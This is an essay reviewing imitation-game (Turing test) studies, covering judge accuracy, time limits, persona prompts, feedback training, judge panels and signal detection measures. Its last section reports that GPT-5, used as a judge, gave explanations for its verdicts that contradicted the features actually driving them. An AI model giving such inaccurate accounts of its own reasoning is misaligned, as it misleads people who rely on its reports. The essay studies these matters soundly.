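*The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) describes two sets of 37 games. In the computer game, the judge had to tell a person from GPT-4-Turbo, a language model OpenAI released in late 2023. In the man-woman game, the judge had to tell a woman from a man pretending to be one.

The players sat in separate rooms, had a practice stage first, and played without a time limit. The researchers excluded people from computer science and philosophy from the computer game, which fits Turing's remark in 1952 that the jury shouldn't be expert about machines. Professional knowledge of such programs therefore can't explain the judges' success, though some may have used chatbots a great deal.

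Luck can't explain the result either. Judges who guessed would be right in about half of the 37 games, and even allowing for the small number of games, these judges' true accuracy is unlikely to be below about 86%.

The judges did much worse in the man-woman game, where they were right in 16 of 37 games, or 43%. (One sentence in the paper swaps the counts for the two games, but the abstract and the tables are consistent with each other.) The man-woman games also took longer, averaging about 24 minutes compared with 14 for the computer games. Judges could stop when they liked, so they probably spent more time on the decision they found harder.

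### What the man-woman game adds

Copeland reads Turing as setting the pass mark at the men's success rate. The men fooled the judges in 21 of 37 games (57%) and GPT-4-Turbo fooled them in one (3%), so it failed. It would have failed just as clearly with a pass mark of 50%.

The man-woman game is also a useful check on the experiment. If the judges had caught nearly every man as well, a sceptic could suspect that the set-up gave impostors away, perhaps because people take longer to type answers they have to invent. The men's success makes this less likely, although something in the set-up could still have given away only the machines. Jones and Bergen's games included the opposite check, ELIZA, which showed that their judges could catch a weak impostor. An experimenter could sensibly include both checks.

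However, 37 games give only a rough benchmark. Coin tosses would give 18.5 correct verdicts on average, give or take three, so 16 is consistent with guessing. The interval around the judges' 43% runs from 28% to 59%, so the men's true success rate could be anywhere from 41% to 72%.

This uncertainty about the benchmark hardly matters for a machine that wins one game in 37, but it would matter a lot for a better one. In the 15-minute games that Jones and Bergen ran, Llama with a persona won 56% and GPT-5 won 59%. Llama would fail and GPT-5 would pass if the benchmark were exactly 57%, but if it could be anywhere between 41% and 72%, nobody could say whether either had passed. A 57% benchmark would also be odd because a machine that judges couldn't tell from a person would win half its games and fail.

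More man-woman games would give a more precise benchmark, but each one takes three people about 24 minutes, so 37 games take roughly 44 hours of people's time. The 37 computer games take about 17 hours, because each needs only two people for 14 minutes. Estimating the benchmark to within five percentage points either way would take about 385 man-woman games, or some 460 hours, not counting recruitment and practice.

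The experimenter would also have to choose the people for both games in the same way. At Canterbury, the ban on computer scientists and philosophers applied only to the computer game, so the judges who set the benchmark came from a slightly different pool. That difference can't explain the 54-point gap between the men and the machine, but it could matter if the scores were close.

### Ten games over WhatsApp

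A smaller test by Restrepo Echavarría had a similar result to the Canterbury study. ChatGPT-4 played ten games over the messaging service WhatsApp, and judges identified it in nine. They said they recognised the machine because its answers were more intelligent than the person's, which is how Ben would have caught it.

*ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, a critical analysis by Giunti (2025; final version 2026), disputes the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the Turing test. The participants included five teachers and five students. The judge talked with the two players one after the other instead of side by side, and ChatGPT-4 used only one prompt. The games lasted about seven minutes, though it isn't clear what that figure covers.

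Restrepo Echavarría put the probability of getting this result by guessing at less than 1%. Ten guesses can turn out in 1,024 equally likely ways, and ten of these contain exactly nine correct answers, which gives 0.98%. But the calculation should also include a perfect score, because that would have been even stronger evidence against the machine. Including it raises the figure to 1.07%. A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results in the machine's favour, which doubles the figure to about 2.1%, the value Giunti reports.

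That is still unlikely to be chance, but it gives little information about how accurate the judges were. Giunti gives two intervals for their true accuracy, 49% to 99% and 56% to 99%. The first just includes 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. With one more mistake, the judges would have been right in eight games out of ten. Guessing produces a result at least that far from half 11% of the time (counting both directions), so few researchers would draw any conclusion from it.

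Giunti also distinguishes two kinds of pass mark. An absolute criterion is a fixed score, such as judges being right half the time, while a relative criterion depends on how close the machine comes to a person's performance. GPT-4's score in Jones and Bergen's two-party games met an absolute criterion of 50% but not a relative one, since judges called real people human more often than they did GPT-4.

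In a three-party test the two criteria are usually equivalent, because the two players' win rates can be equal only at 50%. The man-woman game avoids this by measuring how well people deceive the judge in games where no machine takes part.

### What differed between the tests

The table sets the two tests that machines failed beside Jones and Bergen's.

| | Temtsin and colleagues | Restrepo Echavarría | Jones and Bergen |
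|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4-Turbo | ChatGPT-4 | GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B; GPT-5 in the longer games |
| Prompt | Told the model to use formal language | One prompt throughout | A young, introverted persona who uses slang |
| Judges | Nobody from computer science or philosophy | A different judge each time; participants included five teachers and five students | Psychology students, or people paid online |
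| Hidden humans | Nobody from computer science or philosophy | A different person each time | The same people as the judges, in alternating roles |
| Time | No limit; about 14 minutes on average | About seven minutes | Five minutes at most; 15 in the longer games |
| Place | Separate rooms | WhatsApp | A website with a split screen |
| Benchmark | Men's success in passing as women | 50% | 50%, with ELIZA as a check |

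The Canterbury study differs from Jones and Bergen's in all seven rows of the table. With only two results, we can't tell which difference was responsible or whether several acted together. We also can't conclude that people in New Zealand are better judges, or that judges with more time always catch the machine.

Some of Jones and Bergen's other results suggest that writing style may help explain the difference. GPT-4.5's win rate halved without its slangy persona, whereas the Canterbury prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to write formally. If the human chats casually and the machine writes careful paragraphs, the judge can tell them apart without asking a clever question.

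The closest match to GPT-4-Turbo in Jones and Bergen's games was GPT-4o, a slightly newer OpenAI model that played without a persona. Judges identified it as the machine within five minutes in 78% of games. Comparing these two similar models and prompts reduces the gap between the studies from 70 percentage points to 19. The formal prompt, the older model, the extra time, the separate rooms and the different people could all have contributed to the remaining gap.

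Models from the same family have done much better with other prompts. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), an earlier two-party experiment by Jones and Bergen, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, compared with 66% for real people. Jones and Bergen report that GPT-4o with a persona reached 77% in later two-party games. Two-party games may be easier for the machine, so these figures don't contradict the Canterbury result. But that result applies only to GPT-4-Turbo with one particular prompt, and the same model might have scored better with another.

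The separate rooms may also have affected the result. People who come to a university for an experiment have less to distract them than people paid by the task at home, who may be watching television. A hidden human at home could also paste in answers from a chatbot. But most online participants were at least attentive enough to recognize ELIZA as a machine.

### The same machine under two sets of conditions

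Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, criticise Jones and Bergen for not offering a bonus for correct verdicts and for having people alternate between the roles of judge and hidden human. They think switching roles could cause confusion. To see how much conditions matter, they tested a very small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, in an easier and a harder version of the game. Everyone took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

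In the easier version, the judge chatted with a single player for two minutes. The harder version was a five-minute, three-party test. Each person had one role, saw instructions for that role only and had to pass a short quiz. If the judge was right, the judge and the hidden human each earned a bonus that doubled their pay from $0.50 to $1. This arrangement is close to Turing's 1950 game because it gives the hidden human a reason to help the judge.

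| Prompt | Judge accuracy, easier version | Judge accuracy, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Without persona | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| With persona | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

The harder conditions raised judge accuracy by 25 points without the persona prompt and 27 points with it. The persona prompt lowered accuracy by 24 points in the easier version and 22 in the harder one, so it had nearly as large an effect as all the changes in conditions combined.

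Rahimov and colleagues conclude that a longer and more rigorous test makes it hard for a machine to keep up the illusion. The results support "more rigorous" better than "longer", because the time limit, the number of players, the quiz, the bonus and the instructions all changed together. Also, the hidden player in the easier version was always a machine, so judge accuracy in that version is the share of judges who answered "machine". Some of the difference between the versions may therefore come from judges' tendency to answer "human", which can't affect a three-party test.

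### Do time limits explain the passes?

Temtsin and colleagues argue that the machines in earlier tests passed because the judges had too little time. Rahimov and colleagues read the Canterbury result the same way. The idea is plausible because each extra question is another chance to expose the machine. Suppose every question has a one in ten chance of doing so. A judge who asks four questions would expose the machine in 34% of games, and a judge who asks 11 would do so in 69%. If judges guessed in the remaining games, their accuracy would rise from 67% to 84%.

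Jones and Bergen's judges sent each player roughly four messages in a typical five-minute game and 11 in a typical 15-minute one. But their accuracy against Llama with a persona was only nine points higher in the longer games, and still worse than guessing. The judges probably preferred the machine's manner to the person's, and ten more minutes of it didn't change many minds. They don't seem to have been waiting for the machine to make a mistake.

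The 15-minute games are the strongest evidence against the argument from time limits, since they lasted slightly longer than the average computer game at Canterbury. GPT-5 won 59% of them, while GPT-4-Turbo won 3% of its games in about the same time. A 15-minute limit is still not quite the same as no limit, because some Canterbury games may have run much longer than the 14-minute average, and a judge who is unsure after 15 minutes may need another ten.

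Temtsin and colleagues found that the length of a game didn't predict whether the judge was right. This is weaker evidence against their own argument than it seems. The judges made only one mistake in the computer game, so there was almost nothing for the length to predict. They could also stop when they liked, which can hide any benefit of extra time, as it probably did in the five-minute games with ELIZA. Judges made plenty of mistakes in the man-woman game, but spotting a man is a different task from spotting a computer.

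Jones and Bergen did find a sign that time helps. In their five-minute games, judges were more often right about Llama when the game lasted longer, but across all the machines the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Studies with other formats found no clear effect of length. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people trying to tell real group discussions from ones written by language models did not do significantly better with longer discussions, though very short ones seemed hardest. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, length alone also made no significant difference.

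A test in Finland had no time limit, and the machine still passed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports 36 three-party games in Finnish, lasting 30 to 100 minutes. The machine was ChatGPT 5.2, which had written its own role prompt after reading a description of the experiment. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

These games were long, but the judges asked only about five questions each. They also had to answer another judge's questions on the same screen, so they spent much of the time typing and waiting for replies. A judge in one of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games sent each player about twice as many messages. The Finnish result shows that removing the time limit isn't enough to make a machine fail, but it doesn't show what an hour of determined questioning would do.

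The next table lists three-party results from these studies chronologically. Jones and Bergen's figures for GPT-4o come from both groups, while those for the other systems come from online participants.

| Test | Machine | Time | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 5 minutes at most | 35% |
| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B with persona | 5 minutes | 71% |
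| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes at most | 78% |
| Restrepo Echavarría | ChatGPT-4 | About 7 minutes | 90% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, formal | No limit; about 14 minutes on average | 97% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Jones and Bergen | Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 15 minutes | 44% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 with its own role prompt | No limit; 30 to 100 minutes | 47% |

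Accuracy tracks the machine and its prompt more closely than the time limit. It appears to rise steadily with time in the first five rows of the table, but drops by more than half in the sixth. Judges did well against older models, a very small model and a model without a persona, and badly against large models with a persona. The studies differ in too many other ways for the table to prove that the machine and prompt made the difference, and extra time may well have added a few points at Canterbury, but time limits seem unlikely to account for most of the gap.

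An experimenter could test the argument by keeping the Canterbury rooms, practice stage and rules for choosing people. Half the judges, chosen at random, would have five minutes and the rest as long as they liked. A single current model would play half its games with the formal prompt and half with a persona. If time limits explain the earlier passes, the model with a persona should do well in the five-minute games and badly in the unlimited ones. If the prompt matters more, the model with the formal prompt should lose most of its games however long they last, and the model with a persona should do well even in the unlimited games.

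## Are some people reliably better judges than others?

Nearly all accuracy figures in these tests are averages over many judges, which can hide a few excellent ones. To recruit the best judges, an experimenter needs to know whether people's accuracy differs by more than luck would explain, whether anything about them predicts who will do well, and whether training can improve them.

### How luck can look like skill

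Each of the 284 people in Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party experiment judged only four games. A judge who guesses is right half the time, so the chance of getting all four right is 1 in 16. If everyone had guessed, about 18 people would still have had a perfect score.

Real experts are hard to pick out from lucky guessers. Suppose 28 of the 284 were as good as Ben, who is right 80% of the time, and the other 256 guessed. Ben has a 41% chance of getting four games right, so about 11 of the 28 would have a perfect score, as would about 16 of the guessers. An experimenter who hired everyone with a perfect score would hire more guessers than experts. In Jones and Bergen's two-party test with GPT-4, each of the 500 participants played only once, so nobody could have shown consistent skill.

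In *Human or Not?*, Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) at the company AI21 Labs had far more data. They ran a two-party test as an online game, in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a language model. In the first month, more than 1.5 million people made over 10 million guesses. They were right in 68% of games overall, 73% when the partner was human and 60% when it was a machine. The figure for human partners is hard to interpret because many players imitated chatbots for fun.

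People could play as often as they liked, and Jannai and colleagues noticed that some excelled at spotting machines and others at recognising people. But with so many players, some long winning streaks are inevitable by chance. If 1.5 million equally good players each played ten games and were right 68% of the time, about 32,000 of them would get all ten right. Picking the best players from their first ten games and watching their next ten would show who is really good. Lucky players would drop back to about 68%, while skilled ones would stay above it. Jannai and colleagues don't report such a check.

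Measuring one person's accuracy to within ten percentage points either way takes about 96 games, or eight hours at five minutes each. That is too many to judge well in one sitting. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of human- and machine-written news, reports that readers became less accurate after about 30 items and increasingly called everything fake.

### Evidence that people do differ

Researchers can collect verdicts on short written answers much faster than on live games. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) had 230 people judge about 46 answers each. The answers dealt with everyday choices and moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, and about half came from language models in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. Judges were right 64% of the time about an older model and 71% about a newer one. When the researchers shortened the older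 model's answers and added typing errors, accuracy fell but was still better than guessing.

Garcia and colleagues collected these verdicts in 2024, and the models were already old, so the averages are a poor guide to how people would do now. The differences between judges are more useful. If all the judges in the 64% group had been equally good, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 7 points. The effect size that Garcia and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of about 12. Since variances add, the differences not due to luck have a standard deviation of √(12² − 7²), or between 9 and 10 points. About one judge in six would then have a true accuracy above 73%, and about one in six below 55%.

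That difference is too large to be luck. Some of it may come from how hard the judges tried, although every judge earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

A group can do poorly on average and still include some good judges. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) reports that 786 people who had worked in online groups of three couldn't tell human teammates from AI ones, and describes them as uniformly poor at it. But each person judged only two teammates, and someone guessing at random has a one in four chance of getting both right, so a good judge would have been very hard to notice.

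### People who write with chatbots

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found the best judges so far. They first asked five freelancers to judge 60 articles, half of them written by a language model. One freelancer, who edited machine-written text every day, was almost perfect, while the other four did little better than guessing. The researchers then recruited four more people with experience like the best judge's, and all four did about as well.

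One standout judge among five could be a fluke, but the researchers chose the next four for their experience, before seeing how well they judged.

On those 60 articles, the five experts identified 93% of the machine-written ones and mistook 3% of the human-written ones for machine-written. The four non-experts identified 57% and mistook about 52%, so they called an article machine-written about equally often whether a human or a machine wrote it. Their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5, nearly as high as the experts' 4.4.

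The experts judged 300 articles in all, half written by people and half by three models. In some batches the researchers had a model paraphrase its articles or try to avoid known signs of machine writing. The majority verdict of the five experts was wrong about one article, which a model had written. The experts had no training and no feedback on their mistakes.

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, and originality in 24%. The vocabulary they mentioned included words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". Some noticed that every person quoted in an article spoke the same way. The non-experts looked at vocabulary too, but they took any fancy word as a sign of machine writing. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true.

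Even an expert's skill can fail with a new model. One of the five annotators caught at least 87% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% in the fourth, which came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. In the fifth batch, o1-pro had instructions to avoid the usual signs of machine writing, and the same annotator caught none. The annotator had been treating contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both.

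### Reading an article or questioning a player

These experts would probably not reach 95% accuracy in the imitation game. The articles were non-fiction pieces of up to 1,000 words, whereas a machine in a typical five-minute game sends about four messages of at most 300 characters. Words like "testament" also rarely come up in casual chat, and a persona prompt with instructions to use slang would produce the style that misled one of the experts.

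A live judge has some advantages. The judge can ask a second question when the first answer seems odd, and the hidden human can try to help. The journalists whose articles Russell and colleagues used did not know that anyone would doubt they were human.

Ordinary judges don't seem to gain much from being able to ask questions. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) compared the live judges in a two-party test to 50 people from the same student population who only read the transcripts. The live judges were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The live judges had a bigger lead in their earlier study, but the readers in that study came from a different population than the judges.

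The live judges may not have known what to ask. In *Human or Not?*, players spotted 65% of the machines when they asked for something that chatbots usually refuse to do, and 68% when the conversation turned to international conflicts. They spotted only 55% when somebody commented on spelling, because the designers had told some of the machines to make spelling mistakes. These comparisons suggest that Russell's experts might do well in live games if they also learned how to question a player. However, the questions may not have made the difference, since people who ask better questions may also be better at judging the answers. Twenty games per expert would be enough for an initial test.

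### Does any trait predict a good judge?

Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, gave 187 people a test of non-verbal reasoning and then had them judge whether material was written by a human or a machine. Participants were right about 57% of the longer texts on average, while the best tenth were right more than 70% of the time. In a separate task, participants had to pick the human comment from a pair of social media comments, and those who scored 20 points higher on the reasoning test were about six percentage points more accurate.

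Some of the judges in the top tenth were probably lucky. But luck wouldn't explain why people who scored higher on a reasoning test also judged texts more accurately, so this relationship is further evidence of real differences between judges. Empathy didn't predict accuracy. People who spent more time on smartphones and social media were more likely to mistake machine-written texts for human ones.

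Experience with chatbots should be a good predictor if Russell and colleagues are right, yet most larger studies find little or no effect:

| Study | People | Did chatbot use or experience predict accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 9 | Yes, very strongly, for people who used models for writing |
| Rathi and colleagues (*Judging the Judges*) | 50 | No |
| Jones and Bergen, three-party games | 284 | Not consistently |
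| Zhao and colleagues | More than 3,800 | In one of four conditions |

Zhao and colleagues found the relationship only when people had to pick out GPT-5's answer, not when they had to pick out the human's answer from the same kind of pair.

Differences in how people use language models may explain the disagreement. Some of the non-experts in Russell's study used them, but not for writing. Someone who gets recipes from a chatbot every day has no reason to study its sentences, while an editor who has to remove the typical patterns of machine-written text soon learns to recognize them. A survey that measures only how often people use chatbots would put both in the same group. I expect a question about editing machine-written text would predict accuracy much better, but five experts are too few to settle it.

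Experience can also make people overconfident. When Rahimov and colleagues compared an easier version of the game with a more demanding one, they asked judges how much experience they had with AI. In the easier version, against the machine with a persona, judges who called themselves advanced did worse than those who called themselves intermediate. That version had only 41 judges, so the difference may be due to chance. Judges at every level of experience did better in the more demanding version, which suggests that the conditions of play mattered more than who was judging.

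Age is no more reliable as a predictor of who judges well. *Human or Machine?*, the test of spoken dialogue, reports that younger people were better at recognising machines and suggests that they had more experience with AI. Rahimov and colleagues name age as an influence in their conclusion, but their statistical tests found no significant effect of age or gender in any version.

### Can feedback or money improve a judge?

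*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful experiment on training. In it, 254 Czech speakers saw 17 pairs of short texts, each pair with one by a person and one by GPT-4o. A random half learned after every pair whether they had been right, while the others found out only at the end.

The people who got feedback were right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for those who didn't. They improved as they went along, while those without feedback didn't. In Milička and colleagues' statistical model, each further pair raised their odds of a correct answer by about 5%. That would take somebody from 55% at the start to roughly 75% by the end, although the actual scores went up and down a good deal.

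Feedback seems to have worked mainly by correcting false beliefs. Participants tended to assume that the text they found easier to read was the human one, and this habit was much weaker in the group with feedback. Without feedback, people who gave their highest confidence rating were wrong more often than right.

A few people in the group without feedback were wrong about nearly every pair. Among about 127 people guessing at random, around three would get four or fewer of the 17 pairs right, so luck may account for some of these results. But Milička and colleagues suspect that these people had noticed a real difference between the texts and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Nobody in the feedback group did this badly, presumably because anyone who drew the wrong conclusion soon found out and changed their mind.

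Earlier attempts at training were less successful. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites one that raised accuracy to only about 55% on text by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. People had a short lesson before the test instead of feedback during it. Milička and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people got immediate feedback but didn't improve.

Practice without feedback seems to help judges very little. The 50 readers in *Judging the Judges* were no more accurate at the end of their 50 transcripts than at the beginning. *Real or Fake Text?* (2022) reports improvement over time, but in a different task, where people had to find the point where a machine had taken over from a human writer.

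Training judges on one model may not help them much with another. Milička's participants saw only GPT-4o, and may have learned that model's traits instead of a more general skill. The expert's failure with o1-pro is a reason to doubt that such training would transfer. A better experiment would train judges on one model, test them on a second, and test them again a month later.

Turing wanted each jury to judge "quite a number of times" but didn't say whether jurors should learn the right answers between games. If they do, the machine faces better judges in its last game than in its first, and an average over all the games wouldn't show the change. Jones and Bergen avoided this by not telling anyone the answers until the end.

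The evidence about money is weaker. *Real or Fake Text?* confirms earlier findings that incentives are important. Rahimov and colleagues paid a bonus only in their more demanding test, where so many other conditions also changed that nobody can isolate the bonus's effect. Garcia and colleagues offered everyone a bonus, so they can't say how people would have done without it. To measure the effect, an experimenter would have to offer a bonus to a random half of the judges and keep everything else the same. I suspect the effect would be modest, because a bonus can get careless judges to pay attention but wouldn't help careful judges learn what to look for.

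### Five judges instead of one

Combining several judges can also improve verdicts. Suppose five judges each have a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, so one judge's error doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if at least three judges are. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%, because there are ten ways to choose which three are right. The chance is 36.0% for exactly four and 16.8% for all five. The total is about 84%, so the panel is 14 percentage points more accurate than any of its members.

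*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, gives two conditions for this to work. Each judge must be right more often than not, and their errors must not be highly correlated.

The first condition is easy to overlook. Against GPT-4.5 with its persona, Jones and Bergen's judges were right in only 27% of games. A majority of five such judges would do even worse:

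| Accuracy of each judge | Accuracy of a majority of five independent judges |
|---|---|
| 27% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |

Shared mistakes are a more common problem. If the five judges always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right 70% of the time, no better than one judge. In a less extreme case, a machine fools every judge in one game out of five, perhaps because its slang is perfect. In the other games, the judges make independent mistakes and each is right 87.5% of the time, so each judge's overall accuracy is still 70%. The majority is now right in about 79% of games instead of 84%. Even a hundred judges couldn't get above 80%, because they would all be wrong in the same fifth of the games.

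Real judges share mistakes. In *Judging the Judges*, readers agreed with the live judge's verdict on the same conversation 68% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people with their accuracy would have agreed only about 53% of the time. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 between whether one person is right and whether another is.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) studies votes among AI systems, but its formula for correlated errors applies equally to people. The formula implies that *N* judges whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* provide as much information as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.3, five judges are worth about 2.3 independent ones, and 100 are worth only 3.3. After the first few judges, an experimenter would gain more from adding a different sort of judge than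 another of the same sort.

Russell's experts were a good panel because they paid attention to different things. One looked for the names that models often give people, another concentrated on how natural the quotations sounded, and a third on whether the article flowed. When one expert missed all 30 machine-written articles in the final batch, the majority still caught every one.

However, a panel's accuracy doesn't measure how a machine does against ordinary people. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that a test needs several judges because each has a different idea of what a normal person is like, and that their mistakes are an essential part of the test. Averaging the verdicts keeps those mistakes in the result, while a majority vote removes many of them. Against five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, a machine wins 30% of its games if the experimenter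 counts each verdict separately, but 16% if the majority decides.

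## Does a pass show a good imitation or a weak judge?

Judges in the Finnish games with ChatGPT 5.2 did no better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen counted this as a pass, but they point out that you can't tell from such a score whether the machine imitated a person well or the judges were bad at judging.

Zhao and colleagues call these two possibilities a failure of encoding and a failure of readout. In a failure of encoding, the machine writes so much like a person that its messages carry no information about who wrote them, and no judge could beat chance. In a failure of readout, the information is there, but the judge misses or misreads it, and a different judge might easily catch the same machine.

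### How well could a perfect judge do?

Suppose a judge asks how the other player's weekend was, and every reply is one of three kinds. The percentages are invented.

| Reply | People | Machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and casual | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Long and careful | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| A joke | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 80 points. Half of that, 0.4, is the total variation distance between the two sources. It would be 0 if people and the machine gave each kind of reply equally often, and 1 if they never gave the same kind. When a reply is equally likely to come from either source, the best possible accuracy is

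½ + ½ × total variation distance,

which here is 0.5 + 0.2, or 70%. A judge reaches this limit by answering "machine" to long replies and "human" to the rest. That judge is right about 80% of people and 60% of machines. No rule can do better, because this one already picks the likelier source for every kind of reply.

A judge who believed the opposite, that only people write long and careful replies, would be right 30% of the time. A score far below 50% is therefore as good a sign that the conversations contain information distinguishing the person from the machine as a score far above it. Jones and Bergen's judges were right only 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with its persona, at least partly because they misread that information.

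More evidence raises the limit on a judge's accuracy. A perfect judge would be right 72% of the time with one reply from each player, as in a three-party test, and 74% of the time with two independent replies from a single player. A whole conversation could raise the limit much further.

Nobody can calculate the limit for real conversations, because nobody knows how often people and machines would write each possible message. But any successful judge gives a minimum for the distance, which must be at least 0.5 if a person or program is reliably right about 75% of single texts. An experimenter can therefore prove a failure of readout by finding a better judge, but a failure of encoding is much harder to prove.

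A live judge also chooses the questions, and can fail by choosing poor ones. If the judge asks about the weather and both players reply that it's raining, even a perfect reader of the answers would have to guess which player is the machine, though another question might have exposed it at once.

### Sensitivity and bias

In a two-party test, a judge may also lean towards one answer. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates this leaning from skill. A hit is a machine that the judge calls a machine, and a false alarm is a person whom the judge calls a machine. Here are two invented judges:

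| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Trusting | 60% | 20% | 70% |

The machine passes as human in 20% of games with the suspicious judge and 40% with the trusting one, although they are equally good at telling machines from people. The formulas are:

- sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

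The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60%, 0.84 for 80%, −0.25 for 40% and −0.84 for 20%. The suspicious judge has a sensitivity of 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 and a bias of about −0.3, where the minus sign means a lean towards "machine". The trusting judge has the same sensitivity and a bias of +0.3.

These formulas cast some doubt on GPT-4's pass in Jones and Bergen's two-party test. Judges called GPT-4 a machine 46% of the time and real people machines 33% of the time, which gives a sensitivity of 0.34 and a bias of 0.27 towards "human". Without that bias, judges of the same sensitivity would have called GPT-4 human about 43% of the time instead of 54%, and GPT-4 would have missed the 50% mark. The judges' sensitivity for ELIZA was 1.21.

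### People and models judge the same answers

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues published an experiment that measured encoding and readout separately. They took eight short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding from a psychological test, each followed by a question about what a character was thinking or doing. Judges read a story and two answers, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that a judge couldn't spot the machine by its mistakes.

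The judges were 3,824 people recruited through Prolific, and each gave one verdict. Half had to pick the machine's answer and half the person's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged the pairs that contained their own answers.

To measure how much information the answers carried about their source, the researchers trained a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of 12 features, such as length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. It distinguished GPT-4's answers from people's with 98% accuracy, and GPT-5's with 93%. GPT-5 therefore wrote more like a person, but its answers were still easy to tell from people's.

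The table gives the judges' sensitivity:

| Judge | Machine's answers by | Asked to find the machine | Asked to find the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

In this experiment, a hit meant choosing the first answer when it was right, and a false alarm meant choosing it when the second was right. By these definitions, a judge who doesn't favour either position is correct about 65% of the time with a sensitivity of 0.77, and about 55% of the time with a sensitivity of 0.27. People's results for GPT-4 work out to roughly 75% and 71%.

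The same conversion gives about 85% for GPT-5 as a judge, but that is probably too low. Zhao and colleagues calculated sensitivity for each pair of answers from only eight verdicts and adjusted perfect scores, which would otherwise be infinite, so even a judge who never made a mistake would score only about 2.56. GPT-5 was probably right about 90% of the time, which is close to the classifier's accuracy.

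Better imitation explains only part of the fall in people's accuracy. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier's accuracy fell about five points, while people's fell 10 points in one task and 16 in the other.

People did better when they were asked to find the machine's answer than when they were asked to find the human's. This is odd, since finding either one also identifies the other. Jones and Bergen asked their judges to pick the human, so those judges might have been a little more accurate if they had been asked to pick the machine.

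The wording affected GPT-4's judgements far more. It tended to pick the longer answer, whether it was asked to find the machine or the human. The longer answer was usually its own, so it tended to be right when asked to find the machine and wrong when asked to find the human. It also favoured whichever answer came first.

### A cue that stopped working

GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and human judges rightly treated length as a sign of a machine. GPT-5's answers were not noticeably longer than people's. They differed mainly in having more punctuation and fewer typing errors, but judges made little use of these differences and still relied heavily on length. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had learned what older models were like and hadn't updated their ideas.

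They measured this by comparing each group's weights with the classifier's. A score of 1 means a group relied on the right features in the right direction, and −1 means it read them all in the wrong direction. People's score fell from 0.78 with GPT-4 to 0.62 with GPT-5 when they looked for the machine, and from 0.70 to 0.35 when they looked for the human. GPT-5 scored 0.92 in both tasks.

Frequent chatbot users may also have been better at picking out GPT-5's answer because of the clues they chose. They didn't rely on length in the old way, and they correctly used punctuation and typing errors as clues. This fits the idea that regular users notice when a model's style changes. It is harder to explain why the same clues didn't help them find the human's answer. The researchers didn't assign people to use chatbots, so frequent users may have differed from the rest in some other way.

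GPT-5 was much worse at explaining its verdicts than at reaching them. It named many of the features that predicted its choices, but got the direction of some wrong. For instance, it said it took greater detail as a sign of a machine, when in its choices it treated detail as a sign of a person. People's explanations matched their choices better. So an experimenter who uses GPT-5 as a judge can check its accuracy, but shouldn't rely on the reasons it gives.

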